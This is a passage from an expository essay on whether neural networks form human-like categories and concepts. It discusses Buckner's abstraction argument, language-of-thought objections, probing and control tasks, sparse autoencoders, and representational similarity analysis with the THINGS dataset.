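If this is right, the general idea of a triangle is a region that contains both equilateral and scalene triangles, and Berkeley could not find it by introspection because it is not a mental picture. Buckner also uses the argument to define one format as more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in a given range of classification tasks.

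The argument depends mostly on the claim that convolutional networks can learn to overcome nuisance variation. A toy example with a row of five pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light, shows how they can do this for position. A filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs 1 wherever a dark pixel has a light one to its right. *Max-pooling* then takes these outputs two at a time and keeps only the larger of each pair.

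| Pixels | After the filter | After pooling once | After pooling twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the edge moves to the right. One round of pooling makes the first two rows match, and a second makes the third match too, while the row without an edge still gives 0. The last number therefore indicates whether there is an edge, regardless of its position. Each round compensates only for small shifts, which is one reason to use many layers. In a real network, further filters between the rounds of pooling detect combinations of features, such as edges that form a corner or corners that form a triangle.

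Pooling over positions doesn't by itself help with rotation or a change of viewpoint. Later layers have to learn from varied examples that quite different patterns belong together. Vision transformers generally work without max-pooling. Buckner allows for methods other than pooling, and he thinks networks and the brain share a more general structure, in which linear steps that detect features alternate with non-linear steps that make the result tolerant to variation.

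The toy example also loses more information than a real network does. Buckner cites work by Ha Hong and colleagues (2016), who found that information about nuisance properties, such as an object's position, was easiest to read from the deepest layers. A trained network apparently separates category from position and keeps both readable, which is closer to Hume's comparison of globes than to Locke's view that abstraction leaves details out. The surviving information also helps networks produce specific examples from abstract categories. One network that Buckner describes drew chairs from many angles, as well as new chairs intermediate between two others. But pooling discards some details, so researchers have to supply them through extra assumptions or additional trained layers.

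Buckner has more difficulty explaining where the standard of relevance comes from. A classifier learns to ignore position because people have labelled cats "cat" wherever they appear in the picture, so the labellers had already done some of the abstracting. Some networks learn without labels, by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph, but their designers decide what the network should ignore when they choose the alterations. Buckner's examples therefore don't show a system reaching human categories from sensory experience alone. This doesn't refute his account of the mechanism, because children also get help from other people's words.

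The comparison with the brain is less secure. Changes to an image that people can barely see can make a network confidently mislabel it. Buckner replies that a model can capture the general mechanism without reproducing every judgement. He also relies on the match between network layers and successive visual areas, but the branched network described in the previous section predicted those areas about as well, even though its layers don't form a single hierarchy.

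### Appearances, kinds and relations

According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on Buckner's later book, he now makes the broader claim that suitably designed and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties. How far his 2018 argument supports this claim depends on what a system has to abstract from.

*Abstraction over appearance* means ignoring differences between views of the same thing or the same kind of thing, such as a robin seen from the front and from behind. Filtering and pooling are well suited to this.

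*Abstraction over kinds* means ignoring differences between kinds of thing, as when someone groups robins and penguins as birds, and then birds and bats as animals. This takes more than tolerance to changes of position or angle, because no shift or rotation turns a robin into a penguin. A network can still learn the grouping if its training rewards it. The "animal" unit in the toy network of the first section outputs 1 for the robin, the penguin and the bat, but so would a unit that had only learned a list of familiar kinds. Testing the unit on an unfamiliar animal would help to show whether it had learned the category or only a list.

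*Abstraction over relations* means recognising a pattern among things regardless of what the things are. Two identical shoes and two identical triangles are both examples of *sameness*, although shoes look nothing like triangles. Number is similar, since a set can have three members whatever their order and whether they are spoons or ideas. Buckner counts the number of things in a set as abstract by his definition, but leaves open whether a convolutional network could learn to recognise it without additional components.

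His example from outside vision is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It received board positions as symbols, and its convolutional networks recognised patterns across rotations, reflections and small shifts. Go patterns are relations between stones, so networks like these can handle some relations. But a Go board has a fixed layout, and a network that tolerates these changes may still fail to recognise sameness in shoes after learning it from triangles. Evidence for one kind of abstraction is therefore weak evidence for another. A later section covers direct tests of abstraction over relations.

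### Thoughts with movable parts

An older argument against neural networks as models of thought also centres on relations. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that thinking requires a *language of thought*, whose symbols combine as words do in a sentence. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A language of thought would explain this, since both thoughts would contain the same symbols in different roles. If each thought were just a separate point in a space, there would be no obvious reason why a mind capable of one should be capable of the other.

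Gareth Evans (1982) made this a condition on having concepts, which he called the *generality constraint*. Roughly, someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is tired must also be able to think that Anna is tired and that Ben is tall. A skunk detector that can respond only to skunks in front of it does not meet this condition.

Combined concepts are also hard to explain with prototypes. A typical pet fish is brightly coloured, although neither a typical pet nor a typical fish is. There is presumably no prototype of a chair bought on a Wednesday, yet people understand the phrase.

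Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, give the modern version of the argument. They list six properties that tend to occur together in a language of thought, though a system need not have them all:

- It has separate parts. Deleting "square" from "that is a pink square object" leaves "pink" intact, whereas in a picture the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
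- Roles are independent of what fills them. John is the same John whether he loves or is the one Mary loves.
- A predicate applies to a subject to make something true or false, as in "John smokes".
- There are logical symbols such as *not*, *and*, *or* and *if*.
- Representations feed into inferences automatically, without the help of a spoken language.
- Contents can be abstract. A symbol can stand for a bottle without giving it any particular shape or colour, which is what Berkeley said no idea could do.

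Quilty-Dunn and colleagues find evidence for such structures outside deliberate reasoning, in perception, infants, other animals and quick intuitive judgement. They also accept that a mind may contain picture-like formats and others resembling deep networks. Buckner claims only that his networks have category representations, not concepts in the full sense. The two positions are compatible unless a concept is taken to be nothing more than a region of similar pictures.

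Whether networks can have the missing structure is a separate matter. Simply adding vectors won't provide it. If John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whoever loves whom. Paul Smolensky's solution, the *tensor product*, multiplies every number in a person's vector by every number in a vector for the role. With *lover* as (1, 0) and *loved* as (0, 1), this produces a grid with a row for each person and a column for each role:

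| | Lover | Loved |
|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 |
| Mary | 0 | 1 |

That grid represents "John loves Mary", and swapping the two columns gives "Mary loves John". *Systematicity* reports that two common types of early network relied on structure less than people did when generalising, and that networks using tensor products overcame this limitation. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products don't preserve the original parts. In this example, though, multiplying the grid by the *lover* vector recovers John's vector exactly, so the disagreement is partly about whether the whole must still contain its parts or only allow them to be recovered.

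In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, David Chalmers thinks that the debate over the language of thought conflates two claims. He accepts that thoughts have sentence-like structure but rejects the claim that the mind computes with whole symbols as its smallest working parts. A neural network computes with individual units, and its representation of a person, such as John, can be spread over many of them. These larger patterns can still combine in a structured way, and Chalmers considers it arguable that those in large language models already do.

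Defenders of the language of thought often reply that a network of this kind would merely implement a symbolic system. Chalmers disagrees, taking the success of deep learning as strong evidence that no simpler symbolic program accounts for what these networks do. That conclusion is probably premature, since such a program may exist undiscovered. His distinction doesn't depend on this argument, though, and it makes the question easier to test. Researchers can look for a state that stands for John in both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", then swap the states for John and Mary in a running network and check whether its answer to "Who loves whom?" changes accordingly.

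## What can be read out of a network

To swap the states that stand for John and Mary in a network, researchers first have to find them among its activations, usually with a probe. Probes take little compute to train and often score above 90 per cent, which makes it easy to conclude too much from them.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vision network distinguishes animals from other things. She collects photographs that people have labelled "animal" or "not animal", runs them through the network and records the activations of one layer. She then trains a classifier to predict the labels from these activations, without changing the network's weights, and tests it on photographs that were not used to train it. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the distinction is easiest to read. The method also works for parts of speech in a sentence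 or, as a later section describes, for positions on a game board.

A *linear* probe for a yes-or-no property computes a score

*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*

where **h** is the vector of activations, **w** is a vector with one learned weight per unit, and *b* is a learned constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. It answers "yes" if *s* is above zero. With more than two possible answers, the probe computes a score for each and picks the highest.

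In the toy network from the first section, the robin's vector is (10, 1), the penguin's (0, 1), the bat's (8, 1) and the aeroplane's (10, 0). A probe with **w** = (0, 1) and *b* = −0.5 gives each animal a score of 0.5 and the aeroplane −0.5. It separates all three animals from the aeroplane with a threshold of 0.5 on the second unit.

### Perfect scores for the wrong reasons

Two other probes also get perfect scores on the toy network:

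| Property | Score | Robin | Penguin | Bat | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an animal | "animal" − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Can fly | "sky" − 5 | 5 | −5 | 3 | 5 |
| Is a robin or an aeroplane | "sky" − 9 | 1 | −9 | −1 | 1 |

The probe for flight relies on a correlated property, the amount of sky, so it would misclassify a robin on a kitchen table. The last probe has learned an arbitrary grouping. There are seven ways to split four pictures into two groups, and a linear probe can learn five of them from these two units. Arbitrary groupings are easier to learn from larger layers. With 1,000 units, a linear probe can generally fit any labels to as many as 1,001 pictures.

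Testing a probe on new items usually reveals whether it has only memorised its training data, but not if the new items repeat parts of the old ones, as new sentences mostly repeat familiar words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, choosing among 45 tags. They also created a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

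| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did only 0.1 points better than the linear one on parts of speech, but it was far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed around a network. Hewitt and Liang compare them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

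Another check is to probe an untrained network. When Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.2 for ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6 for its second. By accuracy alone, training had added almost nothing to the second layer. But many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do very well just by recognising the word. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers, 26.0 for the first trained layer and 31.4 for the second, which suggests that probes on the second layer relied less on word identity and more on something ELMo had learned.

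*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, though real sentences use it as both, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that a probe can memorise random tags more easily if the activations identify each word clearly, in which case a high control score partly reflects the network, not only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores badly on this measure even if it ends up accurate.

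Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the correlation that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels, so they were detecting more than position.

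### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can find a property only if the property lies along some direction in the space of activations. This restriction is sensible because each unit in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum, so it could in principle read anything a linear probe can.

But a linear probe can miss information that is there. In the toy network, no linear probe can pick out the bat, because its point lies on a straight line between the penguin's and the robin's. A nonlinear probe could pick it out by accepting any picture with a "sky" value between 5 and 9. Using a nonlinear probe makes sense if the rest of the network can do similar computation, but then it is unclear how much of the computation the probe did itself. As Hewitt and Liang note, if the activations have lost no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn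 any task from them.

In their second task, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on, as "red" depends on "bus" in "the red bus". The nearest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0 per cent and a nonlinear one 92.3. The difference could mean that ELMo stores some grammatical information in a form that simple probes can't extract, but it could easily come from the nonlinear probe itself, which scored 93.0 on the control task, higher than on the real one.

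### Features without labels

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. If a network grouped animals by a property that people have no word for, nobody would think to train a probe for it. *Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) decompose activations without labels, and *Position* (2025) recommends them for discovering concepts that researchers had not thought of.

The motivation is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a layer's vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, each corresponding to something people can understand (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). There can be many more directions than units, which would explain why single units often respond to unrelated things.

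An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It turns the activation vector **h** into a much longer list **z**, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild **h** from that list:

**z** = σ(**W**<sub>enc</sub>**h** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>)

**ĥ** = **W**<sub>dec</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>

The function σ sets most values to zero. Each number in **z** gives the strength of one *feature*, and the matching column of **W**<sub>dec</sub> is that feature's direction. Training reduces the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ**, and either penalises large values in **z** or allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

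In a made-up layer of two units, suppose (1, 0) is the direction for *blue*, (0, 1) for *round* and (0.7, 0.7) for *balloon*. The vector (2.1, 2.1) could then be 2.1 of *blue* plus 2.1 of *round*, or 3 of *balloon*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would favour *balloon*, because that takes one feature instead of two, even if the picture showed a blue plate. Sparsity is an assumption about how the network being studied stores information, and the SAE's training doesn't test it.

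### Angels among the birds

Many SAE features look like human categories. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found features that responded to similar images from a single class, and others that covered several related classes. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and found that features in its later layers reflected the hierarchy of categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

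*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) also found sensible groups. One group, for birds, contained a smaller group for chickens, which was divided into roosters, hens and eggs. The bird group also included angels, probably because they have wings. In CLIP, which learned from images with captions, swimming pools and billiard tables came under one general feature, apparently because the word "pool" is used for both. Most of the SAE designs produced hierarchies of only about two levels.

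Examples like these don't show how many human categories the features capture. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs that people had labelled for 312 attributes of colour, shape and pattern. For each attribute, they searched for up to three features that together were active on the pictures with that attribute. The matches were much worse than those of linear probes on the same activations, so the SAEs had isolated only part of the available information. They also used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of pictures meant to differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off. In one common SAE design, adding more features improved the match with people's annotations but eventually made the response to these edits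 much worse. Some of those features were presumably tracking things that often accompany the attribute rather than the attribute itself.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) measured the similarity of two words in language models by how many active features they shared. This measure matched human categories no better than the raw activations did, and its correlation with people's judgements of typicality was around zero. Adding between one and five adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's features, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. In the middle layers, over half of the lost features had been active earlier in the network, so the network may already have used some of the information.

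It is also unclear how to tell a good feature from a bad one. Chiaburu and colleagues found that common measures of interpretability for vision SAEs mostly did not agree with one another. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on how well a verbal description predicts when a feature is active, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did about as well on other standard tests. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own categories. The result doesn't prove that trained SAEs find nothing, because SAEs have so many features that small adjustments to random directions may be enough to make some of them useful. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In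 the more realistic setting, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

### Features that come and go

Training an SAE twice on the same network can produce different features, which suggests that SAEs do not uncover the network's own list of categories. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE's random starting weights between runs. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 per cent of their features. In a smaller model, they shared 42 per cent. Many of the unshared features still had clear descriptions, so a feature can be easy to describe without being reproducible.

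Later results are more encouraging, at least in some settings. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Their SAEs were an eighth the size of the one for Llama, and their definition of a match was looser. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word, and more often related to meaning or grammar. The unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments.

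Even the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so that region is a property of the network. Only the way the features divided it up depended on the run.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56 per cent when the limit was 128, and almost none when it was 256. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that 657 features in an SAE with 1,536 features had no close counterpart in one with 768. A report that a network has a feature for some category therefore partly reflects how the researcher set up the SAE.

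Features can also be matched across models. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, showed people the images that most activated a feature in one model, then asked them which of two sets of images came from the matching feature in another model. People did best on features that scored well on a measure of alignment, and worst when nothing in the training encouraged the SAEs to align.

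### The category in the pixels

Being able to decode a category from a network doesn't show that the network has that category. If it did, a digital photograph would have the category *cat*, because a powerful enough probe can tell cats from dogs using only pixel values, as image classifiers do. Allowing only linear probes doesn't solve the problem, because the toy network would still count as having a category of robins and aeroplanes.

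The argument leaves out whether the network itself uses the decodable information. People chose the labels, and training found whatever weights would reproduce them. Unlike mere information, a representation is a state that the system itself uses to stand for something. Decodable information can go unused, like the information in the disconnected unit in the first section.

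## Whether networks and people find the same things similar

Researchers can compare the distances between a network's activations with people's judgements of similarity. Unlike probing, this does not require them to choose properties in advance. If a network and people both place robins near penguins and far from aeroplanes, they agree about which things are similar, whatever properties that similarity is based on.

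### From 4.7 million choices to one table

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, chosen to represent the concrete nouns of American English. To gather the odd-one-out choices mentioned in the first section, Hebart and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk ten cents for each batch of 20. They told people to focus on the object but did not define what makes something odd. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy example (cat, dog, candelabra) and an ambiguous one (knife, table, candelabra). Choosing the odd one out avoids a problem with rating the similarity of pairs on a scale, where one person's 5 may be another person's 3.

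There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so even 4.7 million choices cover less than half of one per cent. Hebart and colleagues filled the gaps with a model. It gives each object *i* a list of numbers **x**<sub>*i*</sub>, none of them negative, and takes the similarity of two objects to be *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = **x**<sub>*i*</sub> · **x**<sub>*j*</sub>. The probability that someone picks *k* as the odd one out is then

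*p*(*k*) = e<sup>*S*<sub>*ij*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*S*<sub>*ij*</sub></sup> + e<sup>*S*<sub>*ik*</sub></sup> + e<sup>*S*<sub>*jk*</sub></sup>)

If cat and dog have a similarity of 2 and the candelabra has a similarity of 0 to both, the model predicts that 79 per cent of people will pick the candelabra as the odd one out. Training adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices well, while a penalty pushes most of them to zero. The model started with 90 numbers per object, and 66 remained after training. Hebart labelled these 66 dimensions by looking at the objects that scored highest on each. Many were easy to label, such as "animal-related" or "colourful".

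It would be a mistake to conclude that the human mind sorts objects along 66 dimensions. An earlier set of 1.46 million choices gave 49, and with more data a dimension that had mixed plants with green things split in two. (The growth does seem to be levelling off, at roughly the number that Hebart and colleagues had predicted.)

The table of similarities comes from the fitted model, which was used to estimate how often people would group two objects together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. Researchers usually treat the table as human data, but each pair of objects came up in only about eight real trials, so the table depends heavily on the model.

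### Correlating two tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a table like this with one from a network. The idea goes back at least to Shepard and Chipman (1970), according to the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues. Its main attraction, as *Representational geometry* explains, is that nobody has to work out which unit of a network corresponds to which spot in a brain. The steps are:

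1. Present the same *n* items to both systems.
2. For each system, compute a distance for every pair of items. A common choice for a network is the Euclidean distance, *D*<sub>*ij*</sub> = √Σ<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*<sub>*ik*</sub> − *h*<sub>*jk*</sub>)², where *h*<sub>*ik*</sub> is the activation of unit *k* for item *i*.
3. Take each pair once, which gives *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances per system. For 1,854 objects, that is 1,717,731.
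4. Correlate the two lists. A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances. Without ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

The table below uses the toy network from the first section, with its "sky" and "animal" units. The second column gives a hypothetical human ranking of the six pairs, and the other columns show the network's distances before and after multiplying the "animal" unit by 100.

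| Pair | People's rank | Distance (rank) | Distance after rescaling (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, penguin | 1 | 10 (5) | 10 (3) |
| Robin, bat | 2 | 2 (2) | 2 (1) |
| Penguin, bat | 3 | 8 (4) | 8 (2) |
| Bat, aeroplane | 4 | 2.24 (3) | 100.02 (5) |
| Robin, aeroplane | 5 | 1 (1) | 100 (4) |
| Penguin, aeroplane | 6 | 10.05 (6) | 100.50 (6) |

Before the rescaling, the squared differences in rank add up to 34, so the correlation is 1 − 204/210, or 0.03. The network's similarities seem unrelated to people's, mainly because it places the robin next to the aeroplane, which is against the same sky. After the rescaling, the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is 0.77. Yet if the next layer's weight on the "animal" unit is divided by 100 at the same time, the network's output for every picture is exactly the same as before, even though the odd one out among the robin, the penguin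 and the aeroplane, as measured by the network's distances, changes from the penguin to the aeroplane.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicating units has a similar effect. If the network had more than 100 copies of the "animal" unit, with the original's outgoing weight divided among them, the correlation would again be 0.77.

Researchers can choose other distances. *THINGSvision*, a toolbox for this kind of analysis, offers four, including the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Using it doesn't remove the problem, because in the toy network the rescaling changes the cosine distance from 0.20 to 0.77.

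The choice of measure sometimes matters little. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla repeated their comparison of brains and models with a rank correlation instead of an ordinary one, and the results for different brain areas correlated at 0.99 with the originals. With centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives more weight to the dominant patterns in the data, the figure was 0.91. These checks are less informative about the effect of scaling, because all three measures were applied to the same activations and, according to *Contravariance Theory*, CKA is also sensitive to unequal scaling.

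A high correlation between the tables is often offered as evidence that a network represents objects as people do. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The table of human judgements reflects how people represent the objects.
2. The table of distances reflects how the network represents them.
3. If the two tables correlate highly, people and the network arrange the objects alike.
4. Systems that arrange objects alike represent them alike.

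### Similar in what respect?

The psychologist Amos Tversky attacked the idea that human similarity fits in a table of distances at all. The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, but Tversky (1977) reported that similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. People thought that North Korea was more like China than China was like North Korea. He proposed that people compare lists of features instead:

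*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

The three terms measure the features that *a* and *b* share, those that only *a* has and those that only *b* has. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5, and someone knows ten things that are true only of China and two that are true only of North Korea. If each counts as 1, comparing North Korea to China subtracts 2 + 5 = 7 from the value of the shared features. Comparing China to North Korea subtracts 10 + 1 = 11, so China comes out less similar to North Korea than North Korea does to China.

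The THINGS data can't show whether this is true, because picking the odd one out doesn't involve comparing one object *to* another in a particular direction. A model could fit these choices perfectly and still be wrong about the directional judgements Tversky studied.

Tversky also argued that similarity depends on context. In one experiment, people chose which of three faces was most similar to a neutral face. One was frowning, one was smiling, and the third was smiling for some people and frowning for others. Many more people chose the frowning face when the other two were smiling. Tversky argued that the two smiles made people sort the faces into smiling and not smiling, which grouped the neutral face with the frowning one.

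Vote-splitting could also explain Tversky's result. People who think a neutral face looks like a smiling one split their votes when there are two smiling faces, so the frowning face gets a larger share even if nobody changes their mind. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's experiments with faces and countries, and also asked people to rank all the options, which removes the vote-splitting. The choices shifted as Tversky had found, though by less. In the rankings, one of the four studies still showed a clear shift, but the combined effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. So this particular effect of context may not exist.

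Others are harder to deny, and Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 how a theory based on distance could allow for them. His idea was to stretch or shrink each axis according to the context:

*D*<sub>*ij*</sub> = √Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*<sub>*ik*</sub> − *h*<sub>*jk*</sub>)²

The weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is large for features that matter at the moment. Multiplying the toy network's "animal" unit by 100 is equivalent to giving it a weight of 10,000. A biologist might well judge the pictures that way, while someone looking for matching backgrounds would put the robin with the aeroplane, as the original network does, so neither table is correct for people in general. Nosofsky's weights can't account for asymmetry in similarity judgments, though, because the distance is still the same in both directions.

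Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a version of this for modern vision networks. A small added network uses a context picture to produce a matrix that reweights the similarities between three other pictures. In one example, these showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model grouped the canoe and the cart as vehicles and picked the dog as the odd one out. When the context was a deer, it grouped the dog with the horse and picked the canoe, as people had. Across the data, using context improved prediction accuracy by up to 15 per cent.

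The design probably overstates how much context changes people's view of the three pictures. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture and chose the two most like it from eight others. Born and colleagues then grouped two chosen pictures with a rejected one, which they counted as the odd one out. People may have rejected the canoe simply because it is not much like a deer.

Researchers can also specify which aspect of similarity they mean. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collected odd-one-out choices for particular visual aspects as well as for overall similarity. The THINGS table averages over whatever aspects came to people's minds when they saw three random objects. It is a fair summary of how people behave in that task, but the data don't establish that two objects have a single human similarity or that the table captures it.

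### Why some features dominate the distances

The factor of 100 in the toy network was arbitrary, but ordinary training also gives some features much more weight than others. The first section described a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one equally well, while the easy one accounted for ten times as much of the variation in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, report the original experiments. The inputs were rows of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. To measure a feature's share of the variation, they predicted the activations from the feature's value alone:

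*R*² = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h**‖²)

Here **h** is a vector of activations, measured from the average vector, and **ĥ** is the best linear prediction of it.

The network mastered the easy feature almost at once, but the variation due to that feature kept growing, fastest while the network was improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap in variation between the two features narrowed but did not close. Transformers and convolutional networks showed similar biases, though some combinations of design and task reversed the bias. Squared Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over all units, so a feature with ten times the variation of another has about ten times the influence on that distance, even if both features matter equally to the output.

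Hard features have another disadvantage, because there are more ways to compute them. Consider the rule "exactly one of two inputs is on". Two small networks can follow it with different pairs of units:

| Inputs | Network A: "at least one on", "not both on" | Network B: "only the first on", "only the second on" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First on | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second on | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
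| Both on | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two networks can always give the same answer but differ in which cases they represent as similar. For example, networks A and B could each take two on/off inputs and answer "yes" when exactly one is on. A does this by answering "yes" when both of its hidden units are on, and B when either of its two is. A gives identical vectors to "first input on" and "second input on" and puts "neither" and "both" farthest apart, while B does the reverse. The other four pairs are equally far apart in both networks, so their tables of pairwise distances are negatively correlated. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found a negative correlation in a similar example.

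This also affects the noise ceiling, the limit that disagreement among people sets on a model's score. If two people solved a hard problem in different ways, an analysis of their brain recordings would treat the difference as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling by matching only the easy features the two people share. Lampinen and colleagues produced this effect in simulations, where networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled one another, although the latter could not do the hard tasks at all.

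### Letting the network stretch to fit

If the scale of a layer is partly arbitrary, researchers can fit it to people's choices. They multiply each activation vector by a matrix **W** before computing similarities, and adjust **W** until the network's odd-one-out choices match people's as closely as possible. **W** can simply rescale units, for example by multiplying the "animal" unit by 100. A full matrix can also mix units.

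In the toy network, no matrix could raise the correlation above 0.83, because the bat's point lies on the straight line between the penguin's and the robin's. Multiplying by a matrix keeps it there, so the robin always stays closer to the bat than to the penguin. A matrix for a layer of 1,000 units has a million weights, so it can change the similarities much more freely.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared many vision networks with and without fitting. Without it, a network's accuracy at recognising objects told them almost nothing about its agreement with people (the correlation was 0.10). Size and design mattered little as well, whereas the training data and the training task mattered a good deal. Fitting improved the agreement, even for objects that had played no part in it. It also helped to predict two other sets of judgements, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen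 with similar ones close together. The fitted matrices had therefore picked up something general about human similarity. (Other researchers go further and retrain the network itself on human judgements, which a later section covers.)

However, a fitted network may predict people's choices well because the fitting has made up for its differences from people. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with simulated people. They fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million THINGS choices. Several came close to the noise ceiling, and none did significantly better than all the rest. Avitan and Golan then had one fitted network generate choices, with enough randomness to match real people's inconsistency, and fitted all 20 original networks to these choices from scratch. If good predictions identify the right model, the network that generated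 the choices should have predicted them best.

With a few thousand choices, the network that had generated them predicted them best less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The figure was still below 50 per cent with 100,000 choices and below 80 per cent with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP repeatedly came first at predicting other networks' choices, and four of the 20 networks ranked third or worse, on average, at predicting their own. The networks that changed most during fitting were the hardest to identify. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help.

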